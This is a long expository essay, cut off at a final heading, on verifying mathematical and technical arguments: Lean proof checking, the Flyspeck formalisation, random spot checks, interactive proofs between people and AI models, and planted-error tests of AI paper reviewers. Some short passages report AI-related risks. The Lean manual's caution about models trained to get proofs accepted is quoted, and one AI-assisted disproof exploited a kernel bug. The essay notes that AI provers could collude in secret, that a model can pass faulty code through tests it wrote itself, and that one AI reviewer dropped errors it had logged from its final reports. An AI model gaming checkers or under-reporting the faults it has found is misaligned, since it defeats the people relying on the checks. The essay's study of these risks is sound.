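The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The symbol ℤ means that a, b and c are whole numbers, which may be negative, and `ring` tells Lean to find a proof by rearranging the algebra. The second theorem is that the author's version does not hold for all a, b and c. The proof is by contradiction. If the author's version did hold, substituting 5, 3 and 1 would give 3 = 1.

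Commands such as `ring` may have bugs, but each one has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. A bug in a command therefore cannot make a false theorem pass, as the Lean reference manual explains.

The eight approvals in the opening example have no effect here because the kernel receives only a statement and a proof, not who wrote them or how many people believe them. The ninth critic could win the dispute by submitting `wrong_sign`, regardless of the number of approvals. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in *Lean* that this makes Lean a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics, since the proof can come from a source that nobody trusts.

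If the objection is that a claim is false, an accepted proof of the claim refutes the objection, and an accepted proof of the claim's negation upholds it. If nobody finds either proof, the objection is unresolved.

### Faults in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour after that. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account.

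According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug. It had a different one, though, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker still protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in two programs, but it protects less well against an author who is trying to cheat. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading code, which seems wise if the model's training rewarded it for getting proofs accepted.

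### The Kepler conjecture

The history of the Kepler conjecture shows how much a formal proof checker can add to a very thorough review. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18). Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined a long text with computer calculations. Ferguson's programs alone came to 137,000 lines.

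*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) recounts that twelve referees checked the proof for years until they became exhausted and quit. Every specific assertion they tested was essentially correct. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it, because nobody could check all the code. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

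The referees had also missed a gap. The proof assumed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons without losing any cases, but its argument for this was incomplete. Hales, Harrison and colleagues found the gap while writing out the proof in enough detail for a computer, and supplied the missing argument in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). Some of the benefit of formalising therefore came before any checker ran.

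Hales announced the formal proof project, Flyspeck, in 2003, and the team finished it in 2014. It took an estimated 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. The main part runs on a laptop in about five hours. The hardest calculations, nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

Flyspeck showed that the Kepler conjecture is true, but it did not settle whether the 1998 proof was sound. Hales, Adams and colleagues had corrected hundreds of small errors and rewritten the proof so heavily that they could not say the original was free of mistakes (*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, 2015). An objection to a step in a paper can therefore be right even when a formal proof shows that the paper's theorem is true.

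For one part of the formal proof, the team used a different checker, Isabelle, to confirm a list of every arrangement that might give a counterexample. They then translated that result into HOL Light by hand and entered it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project, and no kernel could check it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three papers OpenAI withdrew a day later had none. OpenAI attributed the withdrawals to a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. If anyone had tried to formalise the faulty step, Lean would have rejected it.

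This is only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. The three papers shared one error, so they count as one case. Even if Lean code made no difference, a single case would fall among the papers without it about 55% of the time.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

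The same care applies to the six papers on four-dimensional spheres that OpenAI's model produced in December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one "exotic" sphere exists, a space with the topology of the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. One such sphere is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the proof of one does not establish. An organiser should list which formal theorem, if any, covers each claim, and send the remaining claims to critics.

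### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a faulty Lean version that amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone could prove the statement's negation and wrongly claim that the machine-checked proof refutes Fermat's Last Theorem.

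A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose an author excludes zero but writes that for all positive x, y and z there is *some* n of at least 3 for which xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ, when the theorem says this of *every* such n. The proof takes a few lines:

1. If x³ + y³ ≠ z³, then n = 3 works.
2. If x³ + y³ = z³, then z is larger than both x and y.
3. In that case x⁴ + y⁴ is less than zx³ + zy³, which equals z(x³ + y³), or z⁴. So n = 4 works.

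The kernel would be right to accept this proof because every step is valid, but the theorem it proves is almost trivial. The real theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, so such a short proof is a warning sign. With less familiar mathematics, a critic might not notice anything odd.

Definitions cause similar trouble. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. If a, b and c in the opening example were in ℕ instead of ℤ, even the correct formula a − (b − c) = a − b + c would fail. When a = b = 0 and c = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

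An author can also add axioms, including false ones, or skip part of a proof with the command `sorry`. A false axiom can make anything provable. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends running a command that lists every axiom a proof uses. The list should contain no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones.

### Reviewing statements instead of proofs

Once a checker has accepted a proof, critics can stop looking for bad steps and concentrate on what the theorem says. A panel could work like this:

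1. One critic compiles the code in an isolated environment, confirms that the build includes the main theorem, and lists the axioms.
2. A second critic reads only the paper and writes down exactly what the theorem should say, including every condition.
3. A third critic reads only the formal statement and translates it into ordinary language. The organiser compares the two versions and records each difference as an objection.
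4. All the critics test the statement on extreme cases, such as zero or an empty set, and on cases with known answers. They also look for an example that meets all the theorem's conditions, because a theorem about things that don't exist is true but useless.
5. The critics trace each definition back to a library that experts have checked, and examine any new definitions themselves.

In the Fermat example, the second critic would write "every n" and the third would write "some n". When the difference is less obvious, two critics can write the formal statement separately, and someone can try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. A proof would not reveal that both critics had misunderstood the paper in the same way, so the usual advice about choosing critics still applies.

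Authors can make this review easier. Hales and colleagues included a theorem showing that absolute value, square roots, π, distance and other terms in their statement behave as expected. They also avoided defining density by bounding the number of ball centres instead. In any packing of balls of radius 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres, where c is a constant for that packing. Dividing the number of centres by r³ gives roughly the share of the sphere that the balls fill, so that share is at most about π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as r grows.

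Not every theorem has such a compact statement. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups.

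According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The reasoning is presumably that a wrong definition would probably leave a group out of the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a successful proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as writing "some" for "every".

A checker also can't tell whether a theorem is new or worth publishing, so an editor still needs critics for those questions.

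### What formalising costs

Formalising used to take too much work for most disputes. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, a 300-page text like the one behind Flyspeck would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, not counting the computer calculations.

Thakker contrasts this with 17 hours for the Lean verification of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an hour of computing costs a different amount from an hour of a specialist's work. Still, formalising has clearly become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

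The remaining work is mostly reviewing the statement and running the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and finished only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Haste is also a risk. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

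A review can save a lot of work by formalising only the disputed step. If bisection has narrowed a disagreement to one lemma, the author can enter the earlier results as assumptions and prove the lemma from them. The Flyspeck team did this on a larger scale. Their main theorem in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture follows if certain inequalities hold and the list of possible counterexamples is complete, and they proved those two conditions separately. In a review, critics can still challenge any assumption that lacks its own proof.

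Formalising makes most sense when a mathematical step is hard to judge by eye, a lot depends on it, and a trusted library already defines the terms. It would be unnecessary for the sign error.

### Disputes that no checker can decide

Lean could check the arithmetic in the drug trial, but someone has to look at the hospital records to find out how many of the missing patients relapsed.

A proof checker can settle only some disputes about computer programs. The compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4 both have formal proofs that they do what their specifications require. A critic can still object that a specification leaves out something users need, or that a proof assumes hardware that behaves better than real hardware.

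Some disputes have no precise statement to prove. For example, whether a safety test resembles real use depends on what "resembles" should mean, and reviewers would probably just disagree about any formal definition instead.

### Questioning provers instead of reading the proof

An ordinary checker reads the whole proof, which can be impractical if the proof is enormous. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes ResCertify, a protocol that uses queries about the proof instead.

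A *resolution refutation* is a sequence of steps proving that a set of *clauses* can't all be true together. A clause is a statement such as "x or y", where x and y can each be true or false. Each step uses a rule called *resolution*, which combines two clauses that disagree about a variable and drops that variable. For example, "x or y" and "not x or y" combine to give "y". If the set also contains "not y", combining it with "y" leaves an empty clause, which can never be true, so the three original clauses can't all be true. Refutations can be exponentially longer than the problem they solve.

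ResCertify turns each step into arithmetic. Give a clause the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A step from clauses A and B to clause C is valid if, for every choice of values,

A × B × (1 − C) = 0

because the product is 1 only when A and B are true and C is false. Suppose somebody had wrongly derived "x" from the first two clauses. If x is false and y is true, both clauses have the value 1 and "x" has the value 0. The product is 1, so the step is invalid.

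The protocol encodes the whole refutation as polynomials. A program called the *verifier* then queries two others, the *provers*, for the polynomials' values at random points. A few questions can be enough because two different polynomials of this kind have different values at most points, much as two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. The provers can't communicate, and neither has access to the other's questions, so they can't easily coordinate false answers.

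The verifier always accepts a correct refutation if the provers answer honestly. If the clauses can all be true together, it rejects with high probability, whatever the provers answer. But a rejection doesn't show that the clauses can all be true, because a prover may have answered wrongly about a correct refutation. In a review, a rejection would therefore leave the question unresolved.

Czerner and colleagues tested a prototype on problems with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. The verifier's work took several orders of magnitude less time than an ordinary checker's, and the advantage grew quickly with problem size, but the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver. This could suit a reviewer with a small trusted computer who receives results from a powerful one that may have bugs.

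The verifier cannot detect secret communication between the provers. Czerner and colleagues therefore say that such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed. To use one with AI models, an organiser would have to run the models on separate systems and block contact between them.

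## When to use random spot checks

ResCertify can rely on a few random questions because it first turns the proof into polynomials. An ordinary argument hasn't been converted this way, so if one of its 400 steps is wrong, checking a step at random will almost certainly miss the error. Random checks are still attractive because they take little effort and don't depend on anyone suspecting a fault, so an organiser needs to know which faults they are likely to find.

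### Property testing

The theory of such checks is called *property testing*. A tester reads a few randomly chosen parts of a large object and decides whether the object has some property, such as whether a list of a million numbers is in order. The *distance* between the object and the property is the smallest share of its parts that someone would have to change to give it the property. For a chosen threshold ε, a tester meets two conditions:

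- If the object has the property, the tester accepts it.
- If the object's distance from the property is more than ε, the tester rejects it with high probability, usually at least 2/3. Repeating the test raises this probability.

The tester may accept or reject an object whose distance is above zero but no more than ε. A list of a million numbers with one out of place has a distance of one in a million, so a tester with ε set at 1% can accept it without breaking either condition. This tolerance allows the tester to read only a small part of the object.

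### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published the best-known example in 1990. It tests a function f that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 wherever they match. The function is *linear* if, for every x and y,

f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y)

Every linear function returns 1 if a fixed set of positions in its input contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The test picks inputs x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x ⊕ y), and rejects if f(x) ⊕ f(y) ≠ f(x ⊕ y).

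A linear function always passes the test. If f is at distance δ from the nearest linear function, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. For each linear function L, let c(L) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L, minus the share on which it disagrees. By Fourier analysis, the squares of all the c(L) add up to 1, and f passes with probability ½ + ½ × (the sum of the cubes of all the c(L)). The nearest linear function agrees with f on a share 1 − δ of the inputs, so the largest c(L) is 1 − 2δ. The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L) times the sum of the squares, so it is at most 1 − 2δ. Therefore f passes with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

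If f is at distance δ, the probability that it passes k independent tests is at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. Reducing this bound to 0.01, for 99% confidence, takes about 4.6/δ tests when δ is small. When δ is 10%, 44 tests are enough, and they read at most 132 values. The number of tests is the same whether f takes 20-bit strings, for which its full table has 1,048,576 entries, or 40-bit strings, for which it has about a trillion.

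If the 20-bit table has exactly one wrong entry, each test has about a three-in-a-million chance of reading it. Finding it with 99% confidence would take about 1.6 million tests, which is more work than reading the whole table.

### Property-based testing of software

Property-based testing, a method programmers use, also relies on random checks but has a different aim. The programmer writes a rule that the program should obey for every input, and a tool tries random inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the best-known tool, QuickCheck, in 2000. It runs 100 tests by default and, when one fails, looks for a simpler input that also fails.

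Random spot checks work very well on the sign error from the opening example. The rule a − (b − c) = a − b − c holds only when c is 0. If the tool draws each integer from −10 to 10 with equal probability, 20 out of 21 tests will fail on average.

A hundred passed checks are much harder to interpret than one failure. For the linearity test, a theorem relates the share of failed checks to the tested function's distance from the nearest linear function. Most rules about software have no such theorem. One common rule is that reversing a list twice should give back the original list. A faulty reversal function that returns every list unchanged always passes this check, although its answer is wrong for nearly every list.

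Passing tests put an upper bound on how often the rule fails, but only for inputs like those the tool generates. After 100 independent passes, a programmer can be 95% confident that the rule fails on less than 3% of such inputs. Users' inputs may be quite different, and the tests could easily miss a bug that appears only on 29 February.

AI models can now write these rules from a function's documentation, which saves much of the work. But a rule, like a formal theorem, can be wrong or too weak. If the same model writes both the code and the rules, it may misread the documentation the same way twice, and the wrong code will then pass the tests. It is better for a different critic to write the rules, and to run each one on a deliberately broken copy of the program to check that it can fail. When a rule fails on the real program, somebody still has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong.

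### Twenty checks on 400 steps

Suppose an argument has 400 steps, and a reviewer who never misjudges a step checks 20 of them at random.

| Bad steps among 400 | Chance that 20 random checks find at least one | Random checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 396 |
| 4 | 19% | 273 |
| 40 | 88% | 42 |

A critic who knows where a fault lies needs only one check in every row. When only one step is bad, a well-founded minority objection is therefore as useful as 400 random checks.

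If all 20 random checks pass, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the items are bad. This bound is useful when the reviewer cares about the overall share of errors. For example, someone deciding whether to rely on a bibliography with 400 entries, or on 400 labels in a data set, can tolerate a few mistakes but needs to know if there are 60. The bound is nearly useless for a proof, because every step has to hold.

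The tester measures an argument's distance from a correct one by how much of the text would have to change, which has little to do with how much of the conclusion would still hold. An argument with one fatal error is therefore very close to a correct one. Replacing the bad step with "assume that this is true" leaves no faulty steps, but the argument then supports only a weaker conclusion. In a 400-step argument, this changes one step, so the distance is 0.25%.

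### Making one error show up everywhere

A *probabilistically checkable proof* solves this problem by rewriting the proof so that any error spreads. For example, a simple code takes a three-bit message and, for every set of positions, records 1 if the number of 1s in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Message | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
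| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two messages differ in one bit, but their encodings differ in four of eight entries. The encodings of any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half their entries, so a verifier that samples a few entries will probably notice the difference. Each encoding is also the table of a linear function, so the verifier can use the linearity test to check that it is reading something close to a genuine encoding.

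This code is far too long for real use, since a message of 400 bits would need 2⁴⁰⁰ entries. Irit Dinur found a much shorter construction, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) restates it for *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. A computer can translate the question of whether a formal claim has a proof of a given length into a 3-SAT formula.

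If the formula can't be satisfied, some choice of values may still violate only one clause, which is the same problem as the single bad step. Dinur's construction turns the formula into a slightly longer one that can be satisfied if the original can. Otherwise, every choice of values violates at least a share ρ of the new clauses, and ρ doesn't shrink as the formula grows. If ρ were 1%, 459 random clauses would include a violated one 99% of the time, however long the formula was.

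Re-encoding an argument for random spot checks requires a completely formal claim, so it doesn't work on arguments in English. Once a formal proof exists, an ordinary proof checker can usually read all of it, so the re-encoding helps mainly when the proof is too long for the verifier to read.

### Refereed learning

Random checks are much more powerful when two informed parties check each other. In the simple refereed learning protocol of Canetti and colleagues, described earlier, two provers, at least one of them honest, report what they say are the true values for the same random sample of cases. If they disagree on a case, the verifier runs one experiment on it to learn which prover to believe. The verifier then chooses whichever of two predictive models made fewer errors on the sample.

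With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen model's error rate is at most η above that of the better model. The sample size must grow in proportion to log(1/β)/η². For a margin of five percentage points and 99% confidence, a standard statistical bound gives a sample of about 3,700 cases, but the verifier needs only one experiment instead of 3,700.

The verifier needs both the random sample, which measures how often each model is wrong, and the dispute, which exposes false reports. With only one prover, the verifier would have to obtain its own true values for roughly 1/η cases and keep them hidden from the prover to catch it lying.

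The simple protocol fails when both models are very accurate. Suppose each answers yes or no on a million cases, and one is wrong on two while the other is wrong on three different ones. The models disagree on only those five cases, and a random sample of 3,700 will miss all five 98% of the time. The verifier needs to sample from the disagreements, but it can't find them, and it can't trust either model to select them fairly.

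Canetti and colleagues solve this with bisection, much as Bob exposed Alice's false count of primes. One prover states how many disagreements there are, and the other can trace a false total down to a single case for the verifier to check. Once the verifier knows there are five disagreements, it picks a random number from one to five, say four, and asks for the fourth disagreement in a fixed order. It then uses the same counting method to confirm that exactly three disagreements come before that one, so neither prover can influence which disagreement it examines.

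This gives a stronger guarantee. For any ε above zero that the verifier chooses, the selected model's error rate is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the better model's, and the verifier still needs only one experiment. In the example, with ε at 0.4, the verifier would pick the model with two errors over the one with three, because 3 is more than 1.4 × 2. When errors differ in size, a version that samples more often where the two predictions are far apart keeps the selected model's error within a factor of 3 + ε of the better model's.

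This can require a lot of computation from the provers. If a description of each case takes d bits, there are 2ᵈ possible cases, and in general the provers have to search all of them for disagreements. The search is much smaller for some models. If each model uses only five known inputs out of a thousand, the provers have to try at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

### The provers' cost after October 2026

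Part of this computation is unavoidable, which can be shown without any unproved assumption. Suppose the provers can run the models but can't look inside them. Each model answers yes on one secret case and no on all the others, and one of the two models is always right. The models look identical until a prover tries a secret case, so the number of runs has to grow in proportion to 2ᵈ.

Canetti and colleagues show that even provers with full access to the models can't avoid the search in general unless 3-SAT is easy. Their argument starts with any 3-SAT formula F and one of its variables, x.

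1. Model A answers yes when F is satisfied and x is true. Model B answers yes when F is satisfied and x is false.
2. Choose A or B at random, and let its answers be the true values.
3. If F can be satisfied, the models differ and only the chosen one makes no errors. Since 1 + ε times zero is still zero, the protocol has to pick that model, and it does so at least two-thirds of the time.
4. If F can't be satisfied, both models always answer no, and the protocol picks the chosen one only half the time.

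Running the protocol repeatedly therefore shows whether F can be satisfied, so the provers or the verifier must take about the running time of the fastest 3-SAT algorithm divided by the number of clauses.

When Canetti and colleagues wrote this, most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Brunner and colleagues explain that the exponent in the running time is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

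The construction with models A and B is still valid, so a fast protocol would still give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Only the word "exponential" must be dropped. Brunner and colleagues propose using an older conjecture from 1990 instead, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their exponent grows faster than n^0.99 or any similar power. Brunner and colleagues also extend their results to algorithms that make random choices, as the construction with A and B does. Under that version of the hypothesis, provers with full access still can't finish in 2 to the power d^0.99 steps in general, unless the verifier takes that long. This limit is slightly weaker than the earlier one, but the difference hardly helps anyone who has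 to run the protocol.

The refutation removes one reason for thinking that faster provers can't exist, but it doesn't supply any. Even for 3-SAT, nothing changes at usable sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that an improved version of Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier algorithms only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

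### A person questioning one AI model

Most people who check an AI model's argument have only one model, not two competing provers. That model may be wrong, and the people checking it make mistakes too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats this situation as an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and is unlikely to accept a false claim.

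The claim stays fixed throughout. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass one check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes. A false claim therefore passes a check with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk they will take of accepting a false claim. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

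If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise ends the review, so the expected score never rises. Because the score starts at 1, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When δ is 5%, the risk of accepting a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers. A true claim is guaranteed to survive only if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. If these happen with probabilities a and c in each round, a true claim survives k rounds with probability at least (ac)ᵏ.

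Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule has one conflict, a random check will usually miss it, as with the single bad step in 400, because the check tests the violated requirement only one time in 100. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991, and it takes 332 passes to reach a score of 20. The guaranteed chance of even a perfect schedule surviving that many checks is 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better.

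In their other example, an AI model gives C as the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. C has 400 entries, so comparing 20 random ones with the true product would find a single wrong entry 5% of the time. A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 finds it at least half the time. The verifier picks a random column t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If one entry in column k of C is wrong, changing the k-th number in t from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't match in both cases. As with the encoded three-bit messages, a single difference shows up in half of the places where the verifier might look.

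Five such tests would let a false claim through at most 1 time in 32 if the person made no mistakes. Using assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues estimate a risk of 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for one person who multiplies the matrices in full. Five is the only number of tests that meets targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, because four accept too many false claims and six or more reject too many true ones. The error rates are illustrative because nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out these checks.

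Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questioned another and chose its own challenges, so the guarantee didn't apply. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Surviving a series of challenges is weak evidence that an answer is correct when the questioner can't check the replies.

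### Mixing random checks with chosen ones

A good critic's questions follow the conversation, so an author or an AI model can steer them away from a weak point. Zhang and colleagues address this by fixing in advance the probability that the next check is random and letting the human critic choose the other checks. The model sees each question but not how the critic picked it, so it can't prepare only for the questions prompted by suspicion.

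Only the random checks count toward the guarantee. If one check in five on the conference schedule is random, reaching a score of 20 takes 1,663 passes instead of 332. The critic's own checks may well find the conflict much sooner, but nobody can quantify that in advance.

The right mix of targeted and random checks depends on which faults the organiser fears. Suppose the organiser fears a single fatal error in the 400-step argument and has time for 20 checks. The critics' ten strongest suspicions have a 50% chance of including the error. Checking their next ten would add five percentage points, while checking ten random steps instead would add only 1.3 (half of 10/390), so the critics' weaker suspicions are the better choice.

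Now suppose 40 steps share a mistake, such as a misused convention, that no critic would find suspicious but that anyone who checked one of those steps carefully would see. The 20 steps the critics choose might include none of those 40, but ten random checks would find the mistake about two-thirds of the time.

It makes sense to check specific objections first, then spend some of the remaining time on randomly chosen steps, particularly when every critic approves or the author has influenced what the critics looked at. A small random sample will probably miss a single fatal error in a long argument. If that is the main concern and nobody knows where the error might be, reading every step or formalising the argument is safer.

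The organiser should draw the random checks from a complete list of the steps in the work, made after the author has finished and before anyone starts answering questions. The list should also include the conditions that each result requires, because a list of steps leaves out whatever the author forgot to write.

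## Measuring whether the process works

A review that ends with no open objections may mean that the work is sound or that every critic missed the same fault. The record can't show which, because a fault nobody noticed leaves no entry. An organiser can learn more by running the process on work with known faults and tracking each one through the stages.

### What to count

| Stage | What to measure |
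|---|---|
| Surfacing | Share of known faults that at least one critic raised |
| Surfacing | Mistaken objections, per work and as a share of all objections |
| Narrowing | Share of sound objections reduced to the step or fact that decides them |
| Settling | Share of sound objections that the adjudicator dismissed |
| Settling | Share of mistaken objections that the adjudicator upheld |
| Settling | Accuracy on disputes in which only a minority of critics was right |
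| Whole process | How often a second run on the same work reaches the same decisions |

Valid objections dismissed and mistaken objections upheld need separate rates. If 80 of 100 objections are mistaken, an adjudicator who dismisses all 100 is right 80% of the time but misses all 20 valid ones. Unresolved objections also need a count, because an adjudicator could avoid every wrong decision by never deciding anything.

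Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a process handles disputes in which only a minority is right. If the majority is right in 90 of 100 disputes, a vote scores 90%. An adjudicator who rules correctly on 84 of those 90 and on 6 of the other 10 also scores 90%. Compared with the vote, the adjudicator corrects six majority errors but wrongly overturns the majority six times. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Ten cases are too few to measure how often the adjudicator recognizes a correct minority, because six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 such cases.

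### Agreement and satisfaction

Agreement among critics is easy to measure but is weak evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous, they were wrong on about one in eleven items. Critics can also agree because none of them distinguishes good work from bad. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models read the text without figures or authors' names, and both gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

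Author satisfaction can mislead in a different way, because an author may well prefer a courteous review with a few easy corrections to one that refutes the main theorem. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors who tried the team's AI reviewer found it useful but disagreed most with the weaknesses it listed. Those weaknesses are the part of a review that matters most here, and the authors' disagreement doesn't show whether the reviewer was right about them.

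Even experienced readers can't judge from a review what it has missed. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) asked five people with conference reviewing experience to compare reviews by their system, also called ProReviewer, with those by rival systems. The five preferred ProReviewer to every rival for how actionable, specific and technically deep its reviews were. In a separate test, ProReviewer missed 73% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers.

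### Planted-error tests

A planted-error test can run in five steps:

1. The organiser picks works with no known faults and keeps a clean copy of each.
2. Someone puts a fault into a second copy and records where it is and how a critic could detect it.
3. Both copies go through the whole process, with fresh critics who don't know which copy they have.
4. The organiser checks whether each planted error appears among the objections and what happened to it afterwards.
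5. The organiser counts the mistaken objections to the clean copies.

The second step is easy to neglect. If an editor changes a number that appears only once, we can't expect a critic to notice. Alharbi therefore planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left the evidence that contradicted them in place. The two models found 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. Both models are well behind today's best, but the gain from one sentence is a reason to test the instructions as well as the model.

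The test of ProReviewer used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. An error counted as found only if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses.

| System | Underlying model | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained for reviewing | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained for reviewing | 17% |
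| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained for reviewing | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained for reviewing | 2% |

With 115 papers, a lead of six percentage points could be partly luck. The failures are more informative. ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak or invalid, and revises the marks as it reads. Fang and colleagues examined the logs for 50 missed errors of each kind. In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, ProReviewer had logged the inconsistency but listed other weaknesses in the final review.

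ProReviewer reported 27% of the altered conclusions. If it also noted 44% of the other 73% in its log, the log contained about 59% of them, and it left more than half of those out of its report to the author. For this kind of error, improving how ProReviewer chooses what to report might help more than improving how it reads. It would also take less work, although that depends on how many sound claims the log marks as weak. ProReviewer missed altered results for a different reason. In about half of those misses, it had not compared the changed number with the table or figure it came from.

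### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 errors

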